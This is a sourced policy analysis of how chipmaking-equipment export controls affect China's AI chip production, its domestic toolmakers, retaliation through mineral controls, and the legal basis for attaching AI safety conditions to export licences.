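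China is still far behind the leading chipmakers. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20% by 2028, when TSMC will also have moved to a newer process. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China three to five years behind TSMC in making logic chips.

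McGuire told Congress that China had fallen further behind the leading chipmakers since the controls began. In 2019 it was two generations behind. By November 2025 it was three behind with its best process, and five behind with the best process it could run without a shortage of capacity. This is some of the better evidence that the equipment controls worked, because the gap widened after China lost access to EUV and SMIC could not buy a substitute.

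### Memory

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that they obtained 13 million stacks. Samsung alone shipped seven million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million of these chips.

Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips that year to about 300,000 in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million:

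| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, which smuggling helped to stretch |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The prediction was close for chips with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei intends it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. The smuggling figures are much less certain than the rest because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

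Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI expects that Huawei would make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the figures are 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. As China makes more memory, its weaker processors account for more of the gap, so SMIC's lack of EUV machines could limit China's AI computing power more in 2028 than it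 does now.

### China's share of output

IAPS estimates that China will produce only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026. It does not explain its method, but it must mean computing power, since Huawei alone makes a quarter as many individual chips as Nvidia. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. By that measure, Huawei makes 880,000 and Nvidia makes 23 million.

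The remaining differences between estimates come mostly from what analysts count.

| Source | Comparison for 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | China's domestic output with that of US companies | 1–2% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | Huawei with Nvidia | Under 4%, or 6% at most |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei with Nvidia | About 0.5% |
| McGuire, high assumptions | Huawei with Nvidia | 4% |

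The last row comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where McGuire assumed in December 2025 that Huawei might make two million chips in 2026, twice his median case. His result is similar to Epoch AI's because he assumed more Huawei chips but also more Nvidia chips. All these figures are based on the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) instead looked at chips already in use. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and used the count to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of the four finished AI buildings were running. They then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month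 delay, to work out which chips were inside.

The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. This total is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the world's largest.

The 7% figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and at least two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger. It is also a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing because many 910Cs contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the chip.

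### Official and Chinese figures

The US Commerce Department's estimate of China's AI chip production in 2025 was much lower than most analysts' estimates. According to McGuire, the department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments alone at 805,000, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million.

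Part of the difference may come from how each source defines a Chinese chip. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of US controls, enough for about 1.45 million two-die chips. Counting every Ascend chip gives a far higher total than counting only those with dies from Chinese fabs. The 1.65 million figure also covers several companies.

Chinese executives describe the situation much more favourably. In 2025 a Huawei executive said domestic companies had largely overcome the US restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). More recently, the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX reported that its new processor beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) attributes SMIC's record revenue of $3.006 billion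 in the second quarter of 2026 to demand for AI.

All of this is consistent with a severe shortage of AI chips, because a company can design a competitive chip without being able to make many, and SMIC's revenue includes many ordinary chips. Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

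The Chinese government has given a figure for the country's total AI computing capacity, but not for its chip output. A reader of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pointed to a government speech that put capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted calculations with 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if they used 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk itself counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, half of them Chinese designs.

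### Buying before the rules took effect

Chinese chipmakers stocked up on machines as well as memory. McGuire testified that they bought 15 to 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, which was 70% of ASML's worldwide sales of those machines. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

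Chinese fabs did not put many of these machines to use immediately. CSIS reports that the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. China's production can therefore grow for several years after a control takes effect, as fabs install machines they already own. Neither growth in 2025 or 2026 nor a slow year would prove whether the controls worked.

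Stockpiling also makes the controls look weaker at first than they may turn out to be. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 relied on TSMC dies and foreign HBM, so it was a poor guide to what Chinese factories could do. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out that year.

### From chips to AI capability

Even a small supply of weaker chips can be useful. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, Huawei's chips already appear to be in use in Horinger, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale data centre using the Ascend 950DT.

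Running a model for users is generally easier on Huawei's hardware than training a new one. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. This may be changing, as the Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

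Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argued that hardware limits are a poor proxy for AI capability. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that met the US export rules of the time. Tencent got more from the H20 through software that used only some parts of the model for each piece of text, stored numbers in a shorter format and spread the model's data across many chips to save memory.

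The argument is a good reason not to equate a 25-fold gap in computing power with a 25-fold gap in AI, but it is less persuasive as a case against equipment controls. The H20 is an American design that TSMC makes with foreign memory, so Tencent's success does not show that China could have made the chips itself. American developers can also use the same software techniques on far more hardware.

Chinese developers also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which domestic designs supply about 904,000. Legal imports and smuggled chips supply roughly 450,000 each, and the remaining million or so are in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The equipment controls directly affect only the domestic chips, which are about a third of the total.

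### Separating the causes

The equipment controls probably now limit the quality of China's AI chips more than the quantity. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make millions of Ascend dies a year, and that memory was the bottleneck. If so, more immersion machines would have added few finished chips in 2026. EUV machines, however, could have made each chip considerably more powerful.

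The controls on chips and memory have had a more visible effect on quantity. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, instead of 300,000. This is the largest effect anyone has quantified, but it comes mainly from the ban on buying HBM. Equipment controls contribute by making it harder for CXMT to produce its own HBM, but CXMT is not on the Entity List, stocked up on tools in 2024, and can still buy some important ones from Japan.

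Some of the shortfall would exist without the controls. Samsung had full access to foreign equipment and still had trouble selling its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, which is partly why it had so much to sell to China. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that could buy EUV machines, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost. Huawei's software problems also have little to do with lithography.

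China's subsidies work against the controls. China has put hundreds of billions of dollars into its chip industry since the restrictions began, according to DW, and CSIS notes that the drive for self-sufficiency started years earlier. The money helps SMIC tolerate low yields. Output would presumably be lower without it, so current output understates the effect of the controls.

CSIS notes that China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid progress in electric cars without any US export controls on those industries. This undermines the claim that controls drive Chinese progress. But it does not show how chipmaking would have developed without controls, since chips are much harder to make than solar cells.

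### A world without controls

A fair test of the controls would compare China's actual AI chip output with what it would have produced under different rules. Nobody can observe that hypothetical output, and the result depends on which rules the comparison removes.

If the United States and its allies had restricted chips but not chipmaking equipment, SMIC could have bought EUV machines, and Huawei would still have needed SMIC to make its chips. China would almost certainly have produced more AI chips than it has. Without either restriction, Huawei could have kept using TSMC, and Chinese AI companies could have bought freely from Nvidia. China would have had much more computing power but might have made fewer AI chips at home. Low domestic output alone therefore doesn't show that the controls are working, because it could also occur without them.

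The simplest estimate is that the controls have set SMIC back about one generation. This assumes that without them SMIC would have stayed two generations behind the leaders, as it was in 2019. But it might not have kept pace even without the controls, since each generation became harder and more expensive, and GlobalFoundries fell behind.

A better estimate would require figures that only Chinese companies have. Analysts would have to know how many machines each fab was running and when it installed them, how many wafers went to AI chips instead of phones, and the yield for each die size. They would also need to trace dies and memory to the factory that made them, and estimate how much the Chinese government would have spent if it had not feared being cut off.

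The next two years should provide better evidence of the equipment controls' effect, because Huawei will have largely used up its TSMC dies and foreign HBM. If SMIC's density and yields stall while CXMT's memory output grows as planned, the most likely cause will be the lack of advanced machines. If SMIC improves quickly on the machines it already has, the equipment controls will have delayed China less than their supporters think.

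## China's own toolmakers, its retaliation and the cost to exporters

The controls will lose much of their force if China learns to build chipmaking machines itself, as will any bargain that relies on access to foreign ones. Critics say the controls speed this up, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy an American etching machine has to order from a Chinese toolmaker, and its engineers then advise the toolmaker on how to improve the machine. Chinese toolmakers are growing fast, but their progress is very uneven, and China set out to replace foreign machines years before the controls began.

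### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

*Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that roughly 35% of the machines in China's fabs were Chinese-made in 2025, up from about 25% the year before. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), citing a Chinese research firm, also gives 35%, but puts the Chinese share of that year's spending on new equipment at only about 23%. Both figures can be right if Chinese machines are cheaper. If both covered the same purchases, the average Chinese machine would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

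For each type of tool, the table compares shares of world sales with shares of the Chinese market. The world figures come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Chinese figures come from the research firm Yole Group.

| Tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Chinese share of the home market, 2025 | Leading Chinese companies |
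|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing (flattening the wafer between layers) | 12.6% | Over 30% | Hwatsing |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 30% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Ion implantation | Up 2.8 percentage points in a year | About 12% | |
| Inspection and measurement | | About 12% | |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Mostly machines for packaging | SMEE |

The two measures are consistent. China buys more than a third of the world's chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese toolmaker that sold only at home and had 10% of the world market would have a little under 30% of the Chinese market. Chinese companies have therefore taken business from foreign suppliers mainly inside China.

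Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes etching, deposition and other machines. Its share of the world market for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metal, rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, according to CSET's 2025 analysis. Naura and its rival AMEC each had about 5% of the much larger market for dry etching, where American companies still had 59%. Piotech's share of the chemical vapour deposition market rose by about four percentage points, nearly all of it in two years. Tom's Hardware reports that AMEC's revenue in 2025 was more than five times its 2020 level, and Piotech's about 13 times.

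TrendForce (2026) cites a Nikkei ranking that puts Naura fifth among the world's chip toolmakers in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. TechInsights puts KLA in the top five instead, so the rankings must count sales differently.

Market share is a poor measure of what a machine can do. CSET warns that its data lag behind technical progress and leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for itself, which could include Huawei's. Most of the growth among Chinese toolmakers has been in less demanding equipment. In 2024 they had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition machines, which build a film one layer of atoms at a time and are needed to make the most advanced chips.

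Beijing unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from domestic companies when they add capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The memory maker YMTC has already passed that level at its third fab in Wuhan. The rule helps Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers who will put up with early faults, but it also means that some of the machines fabs buy might have lost in open competition.

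Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). The head of a Chinese industry association said that dozens of companies now make similar products (Yicai Global, *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). Orders extend into 2027, but slow deliveries of components could hold up sales (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). The supply of parts may therefore limit Chinese toolmakers more than demand does.

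### Immersion DUV

SMEE, China's best-known lithography company, had about 4% of the market for i-line machines in 2024. These machines use 365 nm light and print far coarser patterns than immersion DUV machines. SMEE said in November 2026 that Chinese suppliers made more than 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how well the machines print.

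Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share of lithography in China at about 18%. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese toolmakers' 0.2% share of world lithography sales, which would be less than 1% of Chinese spending on lithography. The higher figure may include cheap machines for packaging and older chips.

The more important project is at Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It has started making immersion DUV machines, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna took in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography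 enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing.

Aishengna would be a sizeable supplier if it sold 20 machines a year, since Chinese chipmakers bought no more than that from ASML in either 2021 or 2022. But they are now thought to be running more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). At 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than 15 years to replace them all.

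The machines also have to work well enough, and Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a fab needs good yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of machines cannot demonstrate. Overlay matters most for AI chips because Chinese fabs make them by multipatterning. Fabs also need suitable materials, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

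In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The Aishengna news a month later makes that forecast look pessimistic, and ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats it as an embarrassment for the forecast, but five machines on trial are not commercial production. Regular orders from SMIC for its 7 nm lines would be much stronger evidence against the forecast.

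### EUV

China is much further from making EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that was still years from production.

ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to take EUV from research to market. A lack of money is unlikely to stop China from doing the same, since the third phase of its national chip fund alone is expected to invest more than $47 billion across the industry. The time needed is harder to reduce. One analyst compared China's EUV technology to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's EUV machines 15 years later, around 2019. At the same pace, China would reach mass production in about 2040.

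China could be faster than ASML was because it already knows which design works. It can also learn from people who have worked on the technology. CSIS cites a Dutch newspaper report that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets went on to work for Huawei. But ASML relied on Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, so China has to reproduce those companies' work too. A prototype that produces EUV light also leaves most of the later problems unsolved, such as keeping the light source bright and the mirrors clean through months of continuous production.

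### Did the controls speed China up?

The main evidence against the critics is in the CSIS study of market shares, which combined Chinese policy documents with company accounts and sales data up to 2024. CSIS concluded that China's drive for self-sufficiency clearly predates the controls. A 2006 science plan already called for it, and a 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" policy set targets for equipment:

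| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies supply half the equipment for 90–32 nm chips | 2020 |
| Chinese companies supply 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips | 2025 |
| China makes its own immersion DUV machines | 2025 |
| China makes its own EUV machines | 2030 |

The United States began its recent series of chip controls in April 2018, when it cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers. The Chinese state had invested in the toolmaker AMEC three years earlier, and another Chinese toolmaker, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad equipment controls of October 2022.

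CSIS also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up instead. CSIS suggests that the controls may have made it harder for toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice, or that Chinese fabs may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign machines that they needed fewer domestic ones.

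However, the study does not rule out that the controls affected China's progress. CSIS accepts that they made the Chinese government and companies keener to support local toolmakers. YMTC feared future controls, so in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, it put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology from its production. The spending data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where a reaction to the controls would be among the easiest to see.

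The data also stop before the recent surge. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases in China at 9.6% in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. By 2025 the share was about 23%. Part of the rise probably reflects a drop in foreign purchases after the stockpiling, but Chinese toolmakers' sales were also growing. In polishing machines, China's share of the world market jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the first broad controls. Chinese insiders told Yicai that the restrictions had sped up the industry's growth. American Affairs (2026) argues that they pushed domestic toolmaking to the top of Beijing's industrial priorities.

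The controls probably sped up Chinese toolmakers, mainly in products they could already make. These companies had subsidies, but they also needed fabs to use their machines so they could improve them, and fabs preferred foreign machines with a proven record. The controls gave fabs a reason to risk using Chinese ones. The controls did much less to speed up work on lithography, where China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and had wanted to build its own long before that.

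### The industry's reply

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Reuters). The same week, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, dismissed the threat from Chinese lithography companies, saying they had made little progress and lacked drive, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026).

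These statements are less contradictory than they sound. Chinese fabs have little reason to struggle with an unproven machine while they can buy a good one from ASML, and a ban would change that. ASML would lose sales under the Act, but that does not make the argument wrong. The argument applies better to immersion DUV than to almost any other tool, because ASML still supplies fabs that would immediately become Aishengna's customers.

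But Aishengna started production even without a ban, so continued sales have not persuaded Beijing to give up on making its own machines. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out. If both men are right, a ban would speed up Chinese competition but also deprive Chinese fabs of good machines for several years. Which effect matters more depends on how long Aishengna needs to build good machines and how much the supplier countries value those years.

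Critics also warn that a ban on maintenance could lead Chinese companies to take apart and copy the machines they have, according to IO+. Companies could do this already, but they would lose the chips that a dismantled machine could have made. They would lose less by dismantling a machine they could no longer keep running.

The industry also argues that sales to China pay for research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. CSIS responds by comparing such sales to selling nuclear submarines. If the United States sold submarines freely to China, American shipyards would have more money for research, but China would copy the submarines and keep building its own. This is a fair answer to the idea that sales would end China's efforts. It is weaker for older chipmaking machines, because most of them make harmless products and refusing to sell them adds less security for the research money lost.

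### What foreign toolmakers earn in China

Foreign toolmakers' sales to China rose for several years after the United States began tightening its controls. Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines and building many lines for older chips, while foreign chipmakers held back because they feared overcapacity. Sales began to slip once fabs had machines waiting for installation and more types of machine needed a licence. Chinese toolmakers took some of the remaining orders.

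Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal year 2025, down from more than $20 billion in 2024, although the periods do not match exactly. Tokyo Electron earned over 40% of its revenue there, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis carried by KrASIA. Each of the three American companies earned more than 30% of its revenue in China, according to a summary of the same analysis by the website index.vn.

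Some reports put China's share of ASML's sales at a third and others at a fifth. The figures cover different years, and some leave out servicing.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49% | Machine sales |
| 2024 | 41% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All sales, including servicing |
| First half of 2026 | About 16% | All sales |
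| 2026, expected | About 20% | All sales |

The machine-sales figures come from *ASML* (2026) on HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site. It does not clearly state the basis for its 2025 figure, but the arithmetic supports reading it as a share of machine sales. ASML's total sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, a quarter of it from servicing. A third of the machine sales would be about €8.1 billion, and 29.1% of all sales would be about €9.5 billion. The difference of roughly €1.4 billion would be servicing and upgrades for Chinese customers, which is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that IO+ gives.

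The fall in China's share of ASML's sales to a fifth also overstates the lost business, because it partly reflects higher sales elsewhere, driven by demand for AI chips. The decline has also been uneven. *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Fouquet attributed the demand to the construction of new fabs. Some customers may also have bought early in anticipation of the MATCH Act, as they did before earlier controls.

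CSIS believes the controls changed what toolmakers sold and where, without reducing total demand. If China cannot buy an advanced machine, another country buys it and makes the chips instead. Dassen made a similar argument to investors in July 2024, saying that ASML looked at world demand for wafers and that the country making them "doesn't matter". The argument holds for AI chips, which customers can order from Taiwan. It is weaker for older chips, because China is building most of the new fabs for them and there may be no other buyers for the machines.

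The sales that foreign companies lost to Chinese competitors are easier to estimate. If Chinese toolmakers' share of China's $49.3 billion equipment market in 2025 had stayed at 10% to 15% instead of reaching 23%, foreign companies would have sold about $4 billion to $6 billion more. The controls caused only part of this loss, since the Chinese share was already rising.

The United States has also lost some manufacturing. In 2016 the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of US exports of this equipment there. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, according to CSIS, as the companies shifted production abroad. Chinese customs recorded $2 billion of direct shipments from the United States in 2025, down by more than a third in a year. The companies already have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, though newer US rules on foreign-made machines make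 producing there less useful for avoiding controls.

### China's counter-measures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned news brief. Manufacturers need some of these metals for the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

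China restricted several minerals in stages and later suspended some of the restrictions:

| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 notice, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users or uses | In force |
| 2024 notice, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
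| April 2025 rules | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which need a licence for each export | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths, processing technology, battery materials, industrial diamonds, and foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The details of the 2024 notice come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists the diamonds and battery technology.

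The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China's suspension of its October 2025 rules. China announced on 9 November 2026 that it would extend its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the US suspension from the same day, also until 10 January. Its notice does not mention China, but the matching dates leave little doubt that the two suspensions depend on each other.

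China's retaliation has persuaded Washington to put one broad new rule on hold, a real gain for China because the rule would have covered many subsidiaries of listed companies at once. But the retaliation has not reopened the sale of advanced machines. The United States kept its countrywide controls on machines, and the Netherlands and Japan kept theirs. Despite the truce, the Commerce Department imposed a new restriction in April 2026, when it halted some shipments to Hua Hong.

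Mineral controls can hurt faster than machine controls. A car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop within weeks, while a fab that cannot buy a new machine can keep using its old ones. But China runs the same risk that critics see in the American controls, because if it keeps cutting off minerals, other countries have more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. Pax Silica already aims to secure such supplies.

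In 2026 China also adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If the MATCH Act required ASML to stop servicing a Chinese fab, ASML might have to choose between an American penalty and a Chinese one. But Beijing would have reason not to penalize ASML, because Chinese fabs still depend on the company's parts and engineers.

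## Attaching AI safety conditions to export licences

Advanced fabs everywhere depend on ASML, so a supplier government could ask for AI safety commitments in return for an export licence. Governments already attach conditions to exports of AI chips, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make a company strengthen the safeguards on an AI model. No government is known to have done anything similar with chipmaking equipment.

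### Diversion, security and development

Officials often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which hides large differences between the promises they ask for.

- A diversion condition keeps the goods with the approved buyer. The buyer might promise not to resell a machine, or not to rent chips to a company on the Entity List.
- A security condition protects chips and models from theft. A data centre might have to post guards or encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
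- A development condition concerns what the AI developer does. The developer might have to let outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or limit the computing power it uses for training.

Security conditions help with safety because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But they do not make the original model safer, since a buyer could keep every chip in a locked building and still train a dangerous model there.

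Development conditions are also the hardest to check. An inspector can count chips and look at locks, but has to use judgement to decide whether a developer tested a model well enough.

### American law

The Export Control Reform Act permits controls for national security and foreign policy. It allows the Commerce Department to require licences and take other action necessary to carry out the Act. BIS explained this authority in the Federal Register (2026) when it eased its policy on some AI chips.

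BIS can therefore probably impose a development condition if it can tie the condition to one of the Act's purposes. This is easiest for conditions aimed at misuse, because BIS has already argued that advanced AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, so it could ask for tests of that ability. It has less precedent for a condition meant to keep AI systems under human control, although the president could make that a foreign policy aim. A rough parallel is that BIS considers human rights in many licence decisions, which also requires it to judge how the buyer will behave.

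The Act also directs the department to consider the effect on the US economy and to use controls only as far as necessary. Cremean (2026) treats these economic considerations as a restraint on the government's power. They would count against a condition that drove foreign fabs to other suppliers without making AI safer. But companies would have trouble challenging such a condition in court, because the Act exempts the department from the usual duty to consult the public and from most ordinary judicial review.

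BIS can attach conditions to an export only if it requires a licence for that export. Companies can ship most chipmaking machines to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so BIS would have to widen its controls on exports to friendly countries before it could attach conditions to those shipments.

### Dutch, EU and Japanese law

The Netherlands licenses exports under the EU's dual-use regulation, which requires national authorities to consider foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. The Dutch lithography controls are based on Article 9 of the regulation, which covers threats to public security. In two 1995 cases on dual-use exports, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "public security" broadly and accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations could threaten it.

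The Dutch government could argue that badly tested AI is a threat of this kind. It would also have to show that the condition was proportionate, and a judge might ask why the government was regulating AI developers through a company that sells lithography machines.

A Dutch licence could at least refer to a written standard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which places extra duties on its developer. Those duties apply to models on the European market, so the licence would have to extend them by contract to models elsewhere.

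Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires export licences for the sake of international peace and security. The minister may attach conditions, but only the minimum needed to ensure the export goes ahead as approved. A promise not to resell a machine fits easily within that limit, unlike a promise about how the fab's customers' customers will test AI models. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court enforced the law's purpose when it ruled that the government's refusal of licences for an exhibition in China was unlawful, because the law then allowed such restrictions only for economic reasons. Japan would probably need new legislation to impose a condition on AI development with confidence.

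### Conditions on AI chips

The AI diffusion framework of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to make access to advanced models and chips conditional on safety and security measures. Buyers and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" would get advanced models and large clusters of chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions. Most other countries received a quota. BIS would generally approve applications until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards.

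Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the quota at 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the country's government reached a formal agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security requirements could receive up to 320,000 chips outside the quota.

The conditions in BIS's announcement dealt with diversion and theft, despite the word "safety". They required data centres to protect the most advanced models in storage, and the announcement did not mention any duty to test a model before release.

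In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, but left the text in the federal regulations. GAO later found that this decision was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS formally removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign company that began upgrading its data centre in January 2025 to qualify for more chips would have lost that opportunity within four months.

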